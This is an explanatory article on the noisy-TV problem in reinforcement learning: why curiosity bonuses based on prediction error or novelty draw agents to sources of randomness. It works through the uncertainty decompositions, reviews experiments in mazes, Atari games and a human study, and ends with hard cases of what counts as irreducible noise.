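# The noisy-TV problem: why curiosity bonuses get stuck on randomness

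## What exploration bonuses are and how a television defeats them

The noisy-TV problem is a failure of exploration in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. To encourage exploration, designers often give the program extra reward for encountering something new or hard to predict. A source of pure randomness, such as a television showing static, may provide that extra reward indefinitely. The program then learns to stay in front of the screen and leaves much of its world unexplored.

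### Agents, rewards and bonuses

Researchers call the learning program an agent. At each time step, the agent receives an observation (often an image), takes an action, and receives a numerical reward. Its policy is the rule that maps observations to actions, and training adjusts the policy so that the agent collects more reward over the long run. But to find out which actions are good, the agent may have to try some that look worse than the best it has found so far. Langford's *Efficient Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* defines exploration roughly as taking actions that give up some reward now for information that helps later.

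"Over the long run" usually means a discounted sum. A reward that arrives t steps from now is multiplied by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is slightly below 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 that arrives in 300 steps counts as about 0.05 today, while a reward of c at every step forever adds up to 100c.

Trial and error works well when rewards are frequent, but many tasks have sparse rewards. *Episodic Curiosity through Reachability* (Savinov, Raichuk and colleagues, 2018) defines these as rewards that are zero at most time steps. The video game Montezuma's Revenge is a standard example. Its rewards are hundreds of steps apart even under optimal play, and learning algorithms often fail to find a single positive reward in games of this type (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018, *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*). An agent has nothing to learn from when everything it has tried has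 scored zero.

It could keep acting at random until it stumbles on something. *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) classes this as undirected exploration, and contrasts it with directed exploration, which makes use of what the agent has already learned. Exploration bonuses are a directed method, and an old one: Dayan and Sejnowski, in *Exploration Bonuses and Dual Control*, cite work by Sutton from 1990 for their use in reinforcement learning. The agent computes the bonus for itself at every step and adds it to the reward that comes from the task, the extrinsic reward. In the notation of Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, this comes to

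total reward = extrinsic reward + β × exploration bonus,

where the weight β sets how much the bonus counts. The weight can be small. In some trials on Atari games, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, gave the extrinsic reward a weight of 1 and the bonus a weight of 0.01, without tuning either. Designers can also let the weight shrink as training goes on. Either way the agent now gets some signal at nearly every step, and ordinary reinforcement learning has something to work with.

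### Novelty and prediction error

The two oldest kinds of bonus are for novelty and for prediction error. A novelty bonus is high for states the agent has rarely visited. If there are few enough states to list, the agent can count its visits n to each one and set the bonus to 1/n or 1/√n. The first visit to a room then earns 1, and the hundredth earns 0.01 under 1/n or 0.1 under 1/√n.

A prediction-error bonus requires a world model, which learns to predict what follows a given state and action. The bonus is the model's error in predicting the next observation, often measured as the squared distance between the predicted and actual observations. Schmidhuber (1991), in *Curious Model-Building Control Systems*, explains why this should produce exploration. The agent first earns reward where the model predicts badly. Training on data from those visits improves the model's predictions, so the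 reward falls and the agent moves on to parts of the environment that the model cannot yet predict.

The designer wants the agent to learn things about its environment that will later help it with the task. Nobody knows how to compute that in advance, so both quantities serve as proxies. The agent has little data about a rarely visited state, and a wrong prediction suggests that the model still has something to learn.

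These proxies work fairly well. In their large-scale study, Burda and colleagues trained agents on prediction error alone, with no extrinsic reward, in 54 simulated environments. With one way of encoding the images, the agents still scored higher than a randomly acting agent in 75% of the Atari games. In Breakout, for example, each brick the ball knocks out leaves a more complicated and less predictable wall, while losing the last life brings back the familiar starting wall. An agent that maximises prediction error therefore learns to keep the ball in play, and scores points along the way. The researchers suspect this works partly because human designers lay out games so that new sights and progress go together. The bonuses may therefore be less reliable in environments that nobody designed with a player in mind.

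### The maze, the screen and the remote control

In Savinov and colleagues' thought experiment, an agent is in a three-dimensional maze that contains a goal worth a large reward. The agent also has a remote control for a television, and each press of the button shows a random picture from a fixed set.

Suppose the agent earns a prediction-error bonus. At first nearly everything brings some bonus, because the model cannot yet predict the corridors or the pictures. Each walk down a corridor trains the model, and the bonus for that corridor falls towards zero. After a thousand presses of the remote control, the model may have learned every picture in the television's set, but it still cannot predict which one will come next, so the bonus remains. As the maze grows familiar, the remote control becomes the best source of reward left, and the learning algorithm, working as designed, makes pressing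 the button more likely.

One might hope that the goal would break the spell. But until the agent has reached the goal once, its extrinsic reward is zero everywhere and only the bonus steers it. Even afterwards the television can win. Take the discounting example from above, with a goal worth 1 that lies 300 steps away and corridors that no longer yield any bonus. Walking to the goal counts as about 0.05. If the television yields an average bonus of c per press for ever, and β is 0.01, staying counts as 100 × 0.01 × c, which is just c. Any television with an average bonus above 0.05 beats the goal. (The figures are only illustrative, since the scale of a real bonus depends on how the designer normalises it.)

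A novelty bonus works somewhat better on this television. If the set holds ten pictures, the agent will soon have seen each of them hundreds of times, and a count-based bonus will have shrunk accordingly. But if the television shows static, an agent that counts exact observations will treat every frame as new, because the same frame will almost certainly never appear twice. The number of possible 84 by 84 pixel greyscale images, with 256 values per pixel, has about 17,000 digits.

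### Noise that is always there and noise that the agent sets off

The television might be running by itself, or it might change only when the agent presses the button. Hou and colleagues call the first case state noise and the second action-triggered noise, which this report calls action-dependent noise. The agent has to go to a screen that flickers by itself and look at it, but it can carry a remote control everywhere and use it to produce an unpredictable observation at any moment.

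One possible remedy is to compute the bonus only from features of the observation that the agent's actions influence. That should filter out a screen that runs by itself, but a remote control puts the randomness under the agent's influence. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) reports that a well-known method of this kind is vulnerable to a remote-controlled television.

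Savinov and colleagues tested both kinds of noise in simulated mazes by filling the lower right quarter of the agent's view with random pixels. In one version the pixels changed at every step, whatever the agent did, and in the other they changed only when the agent used a special action. An agent with a prediction-error bonus averaged 23.8 points of task reward without the noise, 7.7 with the constant noise and 7.6 with the action-dependent noise. The scores of an agent with no bonus also fell, from 27.0 to 11.6 and 9.8. Random pixels evidently make it harder to learn any policy from images, with or without a bonus. The constant noise also filled the same part of the view wherever the agent went, so it gave the agent little reason to prefer one spot to another. A test that leaves out the agent without a bonus will therefore tend to overstate the effect of the noisy-TV problem.

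The same experiments accidentally produced a clearer example in a maze with no television. The simulator's standard actions include firing a weapon, and the agent with the prediction-error bonus learned to fire until it ran out of ammunition, apparently because each shot changed the picture in a way its model predicted badly.

### Where the problem and its name come from

The objection is almost as old as the prediction-error bonus. In *Formal Theory of Creativity, Fun, and Intrinsic Motivation (1990–2010)*, Schmidhuber (2010) writes that his first agents with rewards proportional to prediction error date from 1990. His 1991 conference paper already points out that in a partly random environment, a controller that seeks errors will settle on whatever is inherently unpredictable. The model keeps making mistakes there, so the controller keeps receiving reward, although no one can expect the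 model to improve. He proposed rewarding the improvement of predictions instead of their error.

That paper has no television, but *Simple Algorithmic Principles of Discovery, Subjective Beauty, Selective Attention, Curiosity & Creativity* (Schmidhuber, 2007) describes an agent in front of a screen of white noise. The data it receives are highly unpredictable and contain no regularity to find. Schmidhuber contrasts this with an agent that always stays in the dark. Everything that agent observes is predictable and it has just as little to learn, so a bonus for predictability would be no better than a bonus for surprise.

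Two papers from 2018 made the name familiar, though they do not seem to have coined it. In August, Burda and colleagues were already calling the noisy-TV problem "a common thought experiment." Their agents had not had this trouble in ordinary games, so they built a virtual maze with a television in it and found that the television slowed learning drastically. In October, an overlapping team mentioned in the random network distillation paper that a coin flip could attract an agent in the same way as a television showing white noise. Seven years later, Hou and colleagues still described robust exploration in the presence of noisy TVs as an open problem.

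### Two kinds of uncertainty

The coin is the simplest way into a distinction on which most of the proposed remedies rest. Take a coin whose bias nobody knows.

Epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty about the coin's bias, which shrinks with more tosses. Aleatoric uncertainty is uncertainty about how the next toss will land, which remains even for someone who knows the bias exactly.

After 10,000 tosses of a nearly fair coin, an estimate of the bias will typically be off by about half a percentage point, so hardly any epistemic uncertainty is left. A guess at the next toss will still be wrong about half the time.

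Prediction error can come from the model's ignorance or from chance, and its size at any one moment doesn't show which. In an unfamiliar but orderly corridor, the error comes from ignorance, and experience removes it. With the remote control, it comes at first from ignorance of the pictures and later only from chance. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that a bonus that mixes these two kinds of uncertainty is not guaranteed to shrink as the agent gets to know its environment.

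### A proxy under pressure

In the situations an agent ordinarily meets, large prediction errors tend to coincide with good opportunities to learn, which is why the bonus works in so many games. But a reinforcement learner seeks out the situations where the bonus is highest for longest. Maximising the bonus this way makes it a less reliable guide to what the agent can learn, because a disproportionate number of those situations have a high bonus for some other reason.

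Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, prove a version of this for a small invented machine. The machine has an alarm that will ring once after an unknown delay, or never. At startup the agent must choose permanently between two modes. Inspection reveals whether the alarm will ever ring, then leaves the machine's display off. Play doesn't reveal this but keeps the display on, and the display shows random digits and colours when the agent presses buttons. The agent already knows the rule that generates them, so it learns nothing from the display. In both modes, the agent can hear the alarm if it rings.

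Inspection is plainly more informative. Yet if the reward is the surprise of each observation (the negative logarithm of the probability the agent had forecast for it), every optimal policy skips inspection, whatever the discount factor between 0 and 1. The same holds for a count-based novelty bonus over any run of at least 64 steps. Viteri and colleagues compute the optimal policies exactly, so slow training or a poor world model can't explain the result. The result does not show how often realistic tasks contain anything like the display.

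The count-based case is more surprising, because the display has only four possible readings and the bonus for each shrinks with repetition. But after inspection, the agent sees the same blank reading almost every time, so the bonus for that reading shrinks faster. A source of noise can therefore draw an agent away from something worth knowing even if the bonus from the noise eventually runs out.

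## Why prediction error keeps paying for randomness

### The part of the error that training cannot reach

A short calculation separates the part of a prediction error that comes from the model's ignorance from the part that comes from chance. Take a single number that the world model must predict, such as the brightness of one pixel in the next image. Let Y be the value that actually appears, μ its average over many repetitions of the same action in the same state, and m the model's prediction. Then

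Y − m = (Y − μ) + (μ − m).

Squaring the right-hand side gives two squares and a cross term, 2(Y − μ)(μ − m). Over many repetitions the cross term averages to zero, because the deviations of Y from its own mean cancel out while μ − m stays the same. That leaves

expected squared error = variance of Y + (μ − m)².

Training moves m towards μ, so the second term shrinks. The first term does not contain m, so it remains even after the model has learned everything it can. This remaining error is called the noise floor.

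Take a fair coin, coded 1 for heads and 0 for tails. A model that at first predicts 0.9 has an expected squared error of 0.41, of which 0.25 comes from the coin's randomness and 0.16 from the poor prediction. Once the model has learned to predict 0.5, every toss still gives a squared error, and so a bonus, of exactly 0.25, because 0 and 1 are both 0.5 away from the prediction. For the television, the best prediction is the average of all the pictures it can show, a blur that probably matches none of them.

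Changing the measure of error doesn't help much. Burda and colleagues, in their large-scale study, define the bonus as surprisal, the same measure of surprise as in the alarm example: minus the logarithm of the forecast probability. Write p for the true probabilities of the outcomes and q for the model's. The average surprisal again splits in two:

expected surprisal = entropy of p + divergence of q from p.

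The Kullback–Leibler divergence is zero when the model's probabilities are exactly right and positive otherwise, so it measures the model's own error. Entropy measures how spread out the true probabilities are. A perfect model of a fair coin gives each side a probability of one half, and the agent still receives a bonus of log 2, about 0.69, on every toss. As Burda and colleagues note, the agent will therefore seek out the transitions with the highest entropy even when its model is perfect.

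Squared error is a special case of surprisal. If the model's forecast is a bell curve of fixed width centred on m, the surprisal equals the squared error times a constant, plus another constant. Burda and colleagues used squared error in their experiments. But an outcome's variance can be very different from its entropy. If we code the coin as 0 and 10 instead of 0 and 1, the variance rises from 0.25 to 25, while the entropy is still 0.69. A squared-error bonus therefore depends on how far apart the possible outcomes are, as well as on how uncertain they are.

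### A coin against ten corridors

Suppose an agent can choose between ten transitions that its model can learn and a coin toss. Each learnable transition gives a bonus of 1 on the first visit, 1/2 on the second, 1/4 on the third and so on. These bonuses never add up to more than 2 for one transition, or 20 for all ten. The coin gives a bonus of 0.25 on every toss, so its total overtakes theirs after 80 tosses.

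Discounting makes early payments count for more, which favours the learnable transitions. Here is what each option is worth at the start if the agent has to commit to one of them for good, and visits the ten transitions in rotation:

| Discount factor | Ten learnable transitions | Coin |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 7.9 | 2.5 |
| 0.985 | 16.4 | 16.7 |
| 0.99 | 17.5 | 25 |
| 0.999 | 19.7 | 250 |

The break-even point is just below 0.985. An agent that cares mostly about the next ten or twenty steps prefers to learn, while one that looks far enough ahead prefers the coin.

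An agent that can switch freely will instead collect the ten bonuses of 1, then the ten bonuses of 1/2. In the third round the bonus is 1/4 a step, the same as the coin's, and after that the coin's bonus is always larger. This order is the same for every discount factor, because the agent takes the largest bonus available at each step. So making the agent short-sighted doesn't solve the problem. It may delay the agent's move to the coin if the coin is some way off, but the bonuses from the learnable transitions keep shrinking in the meantime.

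Changing the bonus weight β doesn't help either. It multiplies every bonus equally, so it doesn't affect the choice between the coin and the corridors. It matters only when the agent has an extrinsic reward to compare with the coin. Suppose reaching a goal gives a reward of 1 and ends the run. With a discount factor of 0.99 and β = 0.01, tossing the coin forever is worth 0.25, and the goal is worth more than that from up to 137 steps away. Cutting β to 0.001 extends this range to 367 steps. Each further tenfold cut adds only about 230 steps and also weakens the bonus that was supposed to lead the agent to the goal.

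Raising the discount factor to 0.999 makes the agent value distant goals more, but it also raises the coin's value to 2.5, even after weighting by 0.01, so the agent would refuse a goal one step away. A designer can avoid this by discounting the two rewards separately. With 0.999 for extrinsic reward and 0.99 for the bonus, the goal beats the coin up to almost 1,400 steps away. Burda and colleagues tried such combinations in Montezuma's Revenge for their random network distillation paper. Raising the factor for extrinsic reward to 0.999 greatly improved the scores, but raising the factor for the bonus as well hurt them. They used a different bonus, though, and do not attribute the result to noise.

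### How much a noisy image pays

The squared distance between two images is the sum of the squared errors of all the pixels, so the noise floor with N noisy pixels is N times as high as with one. *Curiosity-Critic* (2026) uses a test world of 30 by 30 cells in which half the cells show 200 random black or white pixels, redrawn on every visit. Each pixel has a variance of 0.25, so the squared error cannot fall below 50 on average. The paper uses plain distance instead, which puts the floor at √200 × 0.5, or about 7.07. Four times as many noisy pixels would double this floor and quadruple the squared one. If the designer averages the errors over pixels instead of adding them up, the floor depends only on the share of the image that is noisy.

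A very small amount of randomness can produce a very large bonus if it decides what the whole screen looks like, so the pixels need not be independent. Suppose a single coin toss decides which of two pictures fills the screen. The squared-error bonus is then 0.25 times the squared distance between the two pictures, which can be enormous, while the entropy is still log 2.

Designers often rescale the bonus. Burda and colleagues divided it by a running estimate of how much its discounted total varies, which keeps the bonus at a manageable size but leaves noise as attractive as before relative to everything else. They also measured most of their errors after compressing the image into 512 numbers called features, so noise in the image raises the bonus only to the extent that it changes the features. One can test whether that is enough to protect an agent from a television.

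### A television in a Unity maze

Burda and colleagues built their test, a maze with nine rooms, in the Unity game engine. The agent starts in the room furthest from the goal and can move forward, turn 15 degrees left or right, or do nothing. The environment gives a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and no reward for anything else.

Without a television, agents trained on extrinsic reward alone did not find the goal in any trial, while agents that also received a prediction-error bonus usually ended up reaching it every time. This held for both kinds of features the researchers tried. Random features come from an untrained neural network with random weights. Inverse-dynamics features come from a network trained to infer the agent's action from the images before and after it.

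The researchers then put a television in the maze and gave the agent an extra action that changed the channel at random. They expected the television to be an "irresistible attraction". With either kind of feature, the agents learned drastically more slowly, but in long enough training runs, some agents did learn to reach the goal consistently.

Burda and colleagues do not explain these late successes. One possible explanation follows from the arithmetic above. A learning agent still takes some actions at random, and it gets a bonus in the rest of the maze until the model has learned those areas, so some agents will find the goal. After that, the extrinsic reward can outweigh the television's bonus if the goal is near enough or the bonus is small enough. If this is right, whether a run recovers depends partly on luck early in training.

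It is harder to say how much of the slowdown was due to distraction. The television also complicates the images and gives the agent a fifth action to try, and either change could slow learning. In Savinov and colleagues' mazes, random pixels hurt even an agent without a bonus. The Unity maze doesn't allow that comparison, because the agent without a bonus scored zero even without a television. Burda and colleagues also measure distraction only through task performance and do not report how long the agents spent at the screen.

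*Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025) later measured how much time agents spent in a room with a noisy television in a small grid world. It compared an agent that had a novelty bonus with SGCRL, a method that trains an agent to reach a given goal. The agent with the bonus spent roughly two to four times as much of each episode in the television room, but its success rate fell by only about 11%, against 8% for SGCRL. An agent can apparently waste a lot of time on noise and still do its task, at least in a world this small.

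### How often noise turns up uninvited

Burda and colleagues did not see the problem in their games, but this is weaker evidence about the bonus than it may seem. Their Atari games appear to have been deterministic, meaning that the same actions from the same starting point always lead to the same images. Such games have no true randomness for the bonus to reward, although a weak model or hidden information can still keep prediction errors high.

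Many researchers now add a little randomness through "sticky actions", where at each step the game may ignore the agent's choice and repeat its previous action. The random network distillation paper uses them, and compares its own bonus with a prediction-error bonus on six Atari games with sparse rewards. In Montezuma's Revenge, Burda and colleagues found that the agent with the prediction-error bonus ended up moving back and forth between two rooms. When the agent stands at the boundary, sticky actions have the unintended effect of randomly deciding whether its next step takes it into the other room. No model can predict which room the agent will see next, and the two rooms look completely different.

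The agent with the prediction-error bonus scored 400 points on average, fewer than an agent with no bonus (2,497) or one with the random network distillation bonus (8,152). The researchers saw similar behaviour in Private Eye, where the scores were 33, 105 and 8,666 in the same order, and in Pitfall!, where all the agents earned almost no points. In Venture, however, the prediction-error bonus raised the score from 0 to 1,712, and in Gravitar and Solaris it made little difference. Three of the six games therefore had a noisy TV of their own, even though the researchers chose the games for sparse rewards and not for noise.

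Other results with sticky actions are mixed. *Curiosity in Hindsight* (Jarrett, Tallec and colleagues, 2022) modified a prediction-error bonus to make it robust to noise. Agents with the modified bonus explored better in hard Atari games with sticky actions and did no worse without them, which is what one would expect if the noise had been doing harm. *See, Hear, Explore* (2020) repeated its Atari experiments with a 25% chance of a repeated action and found much the same trends. But that paper mainly tests a bonus based on associations between sights and sounds, so it is weaker evidence about prediction error.

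Burda and colleagues' large-scale study also produced an accidental source of randomness much like the noisy TV. Two agents played Pong against each other, both rewarded only for prediction error. They learned to keep the ball in play for so long that they reached a limit of the emulator, which began to cycle randomly through background colours and stopped responding to their actions. The researchers treat this as a software fault and do not claim that the colours drew the agents there. Still, an agent that seeks unfamiliar situations is more likely than most to come across such faults.

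Natural noisy TVs seem to be rare in deterministic games but fairly common in games with even slight randomness. Researchers later found another one in the game Bank Heist. A noisy TV doesn't have to look random to a person, and the one in Montezuma's Revenge was an ordinary doorway. There is no good estimate of how common they are outside games.

### People in a random maze

*Novelty as a drive of human exploration in complex stochastic environments* (Modirshanechi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a long-standing belief that people don't get stuck on randomness. People do soon get bored with static, but static is a poor test because the viewer has nothing to do and every frame looks the same. The researchers instead gave people a task in which their actions could change what they saw.

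Participants saw an image on a screen with three grey disks below it. Clicking a disk brought up another image. Each image stood for one of 61 states, and participants had to discover how the states were connected. Six states formed a path to a goal. In each of these, one disk led a step forward and another led to one of two trap states, from which the participant had to start the path again. The third disk usually did nothing, but in the fourth state it led at random to one of 50 other states, none of which held a reward. In each of those 50, one disk always led back to the path and the other two led to another of the 50 at random.

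The participants knew that there were three goals, worth 2, 3 and 4 Swiss francs, and that they had to find a goal five times. They did not know that the chance of the path leading to more than one of the goals was only about one in a hundred million. The researchers assigned the value of the goal they kept reaching at random. Some participants therefore kept finding 2 francs and had reason to hope for more, while others found 4 francs the first time and had nothing better to look for. Of 63 participants, two did not finish and four took far longer than the rest. The analysis covers the other 57: 21 in the 2-franc group, 19 in the 3-franc group and 17 in the 4-franc group.

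During the first search, people learned to avoid the traps and spent a growing share of their time in the random part. After they found the goal, how much more they explored depended on how much the goal was worth. The 2-franc group searched longest and spent the largest share of its time in the random part. Its searches did not get shorter from the second round to the fifth, although in principle participants could have worked out that the random part led nowhere. Some people in the 4-franc group also kept going back to the random part.

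Many participants knew the way out of the traps. When the researchers later asked everyone to draw the connections between a selection of the images, 30 of the 57 drew the whole path from the traps to the last state before the goal, and at least 75% drew each individual link.

The 2-franc group's search of the random part was partly sensible. They had been told the truth about the better goals, and a large region full of unfamiliar images is a reasonable place to look for one. Modirshanechi and colleagues agree that it was rational for this group to keep searching, but argue that it searched the random part too much. The 4-franc group gives clearer evidence of a noisy-TV effect, because its members already had the best prize. But this group went to the random part less, and only some of its members went there at all. Clicking took time but no money, so the experiment doesn't show how much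 people would pay to keep exploring.

### Which bonus fits people best

The researchers fitted four models to the participants' choices. All four learn from extrinsic reward in the same way, and three of them add a bonus. The surprise model's bonus is surprisal, and the novelty model's bonus does not depend on how the participant reached a state. The information-gain model rewards changes in the participant's beliefs about how the states connect. The fourth model has no bonus and explores only because its initial value estimates for untried actions are high.

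Modirshanechi and colleagues first simulated 500 agents for each of the three bonuses, with no extrinsic reward. All three bonuses helped on the first search. The median surprise-seeking agent reached the goal in 74 actions, against 68 for novelty, 57 for information gain and 236 for an agent acting at random. By the fifth search, more than half of the surprise-seeking agents were still stuck in the random part after 3,000 actions, even though a discount factor of 0.7 made them very short-sighted. A surprise-seeking agent with a perfect model still receives a bonus of log 50, about 3.9, for every jump between the 50 states, and close to nothing on the familiar path. Novelty-seeking agents also spent more time in the random part as the rounds went on, while agents seeking information gain spent less.

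People did not behave like the surprise-seekers. The median participant needed fewer than 100 actions for a search. The researchers fitted each model to some of the participants and used it to predict the others. Novelty was the best model for most people, followed by information gain, and it was also the best within each of the three groups. It predicted over 40% of individual choices in the first round and over 60% in the last, compared with 33% for guessing. In simulations with the fitted settings, 35% of the surprise-seeking agents took so long that the researchers excluded them, compared with 13% of the novelty-seeking agents and about 10% of the real participants.

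In an earlier experiment with no random region, the same group also found that novelty explained people's choices better than surprise or uncertainty (Xu, Modirshanechi and colleagues, 2021, *Novelty is not surprise*). They add that this may depend on the task, because people looking for a reward have good reason to try places they have rarely been, while people asked to draw the most accurate map might do better to seek out what they are unsure of.

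The persistence of the 2-franc group doesn't by itself rule out information gain, because the fitted models allow for forgetting, and someone who forgets always has something to relearn. The case for novelty therefore rests on how well the models fit, and each model with a bonus has 27 adjustable parameters. Modirshanechi and colleagues regard the novelty model as a good summary of the data and do not claim that it describes what goes on in people's heads. They compare the 4-franc participants who kept clicking to people who scroll through short videos when they have better things to do. On that account, people are attracted to a supply of things they have rarely or never seen rather than to unpredictability, although both attractions lead them to the same screen.

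## What counts as irreducible

Noise can waste an agent's time. In *Disentangling Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty in Reinforcement Learning*, Charpentier, Senanayake and colleagues (2022) point out that a region where the environment behaves unpredictably may also be dangerous to explore. A designer who wants the bonus to reward only epistemic uncertainty needs a formula that separates it from aleatoric uncertainty.

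### Splitting the entropy of a forecast

The earlier split of average surprisal used the true probabilities, which the agent doesn't know. It can do a similar calculation with its own beliefs. Suppose it has several hypotheses about what produces the next observation Y, and gives each hypothesis θ a probability. Its overall forecast is the average of the hypotheses' forecasts, weighted by those probabilities. Then

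H(Y) = E[H(Y | θ)] + I(Y; θ),

or in words,

entropy of the overall forecast = average entropy under each hypothesis + mutual information.

The left-hand side is the agent's total uncertainty about Y. The average entropy is the aleatoric term. To compute it, the agent assumes that one hypothesis is true, calculates how uncertain it would still be about Y, repeats this for every hypothesis, and averages the results. *Ensemble-based Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) explains that fixing one hypothesis removes the epistemic uncertainty, but the agent has to average because it doesn't know which one to fix.

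The mutual information is the epistemic term. It measures how much the agent's uncertainty about Y would fall, on average, if it learned which hypothesis was true. It also measures how much the agent would learn about the hypotheses, on average, by seeing Y, which is why some exploration bonuses use it. If the forecast for Y is the same under every hypothesis, the mutual information is zero.

The table shows the split for three agents about to see a coin toss. Values are in bits (base-2 logarithms).

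| What the agent believes about the coin | Total | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is certainly fair | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Every bias is equally likely | 1 | 0.72 | 0.28 |
| It has two heads or two tails, with equal probability | 1 | 0 | 1 |

All three agents put the chance of heads at 50%, so a surprisal bonus gives each of them one bit for the next toss, but they stand to learn very different amounts from it. The agent that thinks the coin has either two heads or two tails will know which after one toss. The agent that considers every bias equally likely learns more slowly. After 100 tosses, half of them heads, its epistemic term has fallen to about 0.007 bits.

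### Four reasons for a wrong prediction

In the random network distillation paper, Burda and colleagues list four sources of prediction error:

- **Little data.** The model has seen few similar examples.
- **Stochasticity.** The outcome is random.
- **Misspecification.** The model lacks some necessary information, or it is too simple to represent the true process.
- **Learning dynamics.** The model could represent the process well, but training fails to find the right settings.

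An exploration bonus rewards visits, so it should reward only prediction errors that more visits can reduce. These errors come from having little data, and they make prediction error usable as a bonus. More visits don't make a coin flip predictable. If the error remains because training failed, the remedy is usually to train differently on the data the agent already has.

Error from a misspecified model can look just like noise. Suppose y is exactly x², with x spread evenly between −1 and 1, and the model can only fit straight lines. Its best fit is a flat line at 1/3, which leaves an average squared error of about 0.089. Nothing here is random, yet more examples will not lower the error below that. A model that could fit a parabola would remove it.

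The entropy formula has only two terms, aleatoric and epistemic, so the straight-line model's error has to go into one of them. *Position* (Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci, 2025) describes a disagreement about which. Some researchers call such an error aleatoric because unlimited data will not remove it, while others object that a better model would. If the agent's hypotheses consist of straight lines plus an adjustable amount of noise, it will become confident that y is a constant plus noise. The formula then gives almost no epistemic uncertainty, and a bonus based on that term falls to almost zero. The agent avoids getting stuck, but it also abandons something a better model could have learned.

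### Facts out of sight

A coin toss and an unfamiliar corridor are easy to classify. In harder cases, it helps to ask what would reduce the uncertainty and whether the agent has access to it.

Whether uncertainty is irreducible can depend on what the agent is able to observe. When a shuffled deck lies face down, the order of the cards is already fixed, but an agent predicting the top card still faces log₂ 52, or about 5.7 bits, of uncertainty. Studying other shuffled decks won't reduce it, but turning over the card removes all of it. The uncertainty is therefore epistemic for an agent that can turn over the card, but effectively irreducible, as with a die roll, for one that must bet before anyone touches the deck.

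If the agent can also reshuffle, it can turn up a card, shuffle and repeat this forever. If its hypotheses are about the order of the current deck, each card gives it 5.7 bits of information about that order. If they are about how shuffled decks behave in general, a well-trained agent has nothing left to learn, and the same 5.7 bits are aleatoric. The designer determines which case applies by choosing what θ stands for. With a poor choice, the agent can get stuck on the deck as it would on a noisy TV, even though all its uncertainty is epistemic.

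A hidden variable raises a similar problem. Suppose a door opens or shuts according to the temperature of a boiler in another room. The door may look random to an agent with only a camera, but an agent with a thermometer can predict it perfectly. *JUCAL* (2026) makes the general point that measuring additional features can reduce uncertainty that people call irreducible.

Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, illustrates this with a hidden bit that is 0 or 1 with equal probability. In one place, outcomes are fair coin tosses regardless of the bit, and in another, the outcome equals the bit. An agent that collects data only in the first place never learns anything about the second, so the mutual information between the bit and the outcome in the second place stays at one bit. One observation there reduces it to zero.

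Researchers often define epistemic uncertainty as the part that more training data removes, and measure it by the mutual information. Young proves that this definition and this measure contradict each other. The hidden bit counts as entirely epistemic under the formula, but more data of the same kind does not reveal it. Young therefore adds a third category, "mechanism-reducible" uncertainty, which the agent can reduce only by changing where its data come from.

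An agent that looks in the second location by chance, once in 10,000 steps on average, will still have about 90% of its uncertainty after 1,000 steps. An exploration bonus should send it there sooner. But the bonus has to reward visiting the location that reveals the bit, because rewarding coin tosses at the first location would only create another noisy TV.

### Problems of computing power

Computers usually produce static with a pseudo-random generator, a program that expands a short number, the seed, into a long sequence that looks random. The static in simulated mazes presumably comes from such a program. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) discusses generators so strong that no efficient program without the seed can guess the next bit noticeably better than chance. Cryptographers conjecture that such generators exist, but nobody has proved it.

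An agent with unlimited computing power could try every seed. If the seed has 128 bits, a few hundred bits of static would almost certainly rule out all seeds but one, and the agent could then predict the rest of the broadcast. But trying all of the about 3.4 × 10³⁸ seeds would take around ten trillion years at a billion billion seeds per second. With a 32-bit seed, a machine that tries ten million seeds per second needs about seven minutes. The agent has enough data almost at once in both cases, so whether the static is irreducible depends on the length of the seed and the speed of the machine.

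An encrypted video stream poses the same problem, except that an agent may have the key and see a film where others see noise. More computing power is unlikely to help an agent without the key, but searching its environment might, if someone has left the key written down in a drawer, for example.

A double pendulum, which has a second arm hung from the end of the first, follows simple deterministic laws. But when it swings hard, its motion is chaotic, and small errors in measuring its starting position grow exponentially. If they double every second, an error of a millimetre becomes about a metre in ten seconds, and measuring a thousand times more precisely extends the forecast by only ten seconds. An agent may therefore predict the next second well and the next minute hardly at all. Finzi and colleagues note that an observer that can't predict a chaotic system far ahead may still learn how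 often its different states occur. More data improves the long-range forecast only until the observer has learned those frequencies.

*Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) likewise treats a die roll as random only to a model that doesn't track the microscopic details. It adds that this view has limits in fundamental physics, where the theory itself contains irreducible uncertainty. On the standard reading of quantum mechanics, no sensor or computer could predict when a radioactive atom will decay. So some noise is probably irreducible for every agent, but an agent can't recognise it just by looking.

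### Endless films

The last hard case is a television that shows a new film every evening and never repeats one. The films have plenty of structure that a model can learn, such as how faces move, what usually follows a gunshot and how directors cut between speakers. A small world model will soon reach its limit and treat the rest as noise, but a large one might keep improving for years.

A bonus that perfectly separated epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty would keep rewarding this agent for watching the films, and this would be correct by the bonus's own criterion, because the agent is learning from them. Strictly speaking, then, the films are not a noisy TV, but the agent still doesn't explore the maze.

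Finzi and colleagues propose a measure called epiplexity, the amount of structure that an observer with limited computing power can extract from data. It is low for random pixels and should be high for films. But they stress that it does not measure whether the structure is relevant to any particular task. An agent watching films can learn a great deal that its designer has no use for. This is a weakness of rewarding learning at all, so better estimates of uncertainty will not fix it.

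### Why the data cannot settle the question

Suppose two televisions show static, one from a truly random physical process and the other from a strong pseudo-random generator whose seed is on a label under the set. An agent could learn to predict the second by lifting the set and reading the seed, but nothing would let it predict the first. No feasible test can tell the pictures apart, so a practical bonus that depends only on the pictures must treat both as reducible or both as irreducible, and will be wrong about one of them. The same argument applies to the boiler door and a door controlled by a true coin toss, if the agent has only a camera.

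Whether uncertainty is irreducible therefore depends on the class of models, the possible observations, and the limits on time and computing power. The designer has to choose these, explicitly or by default.

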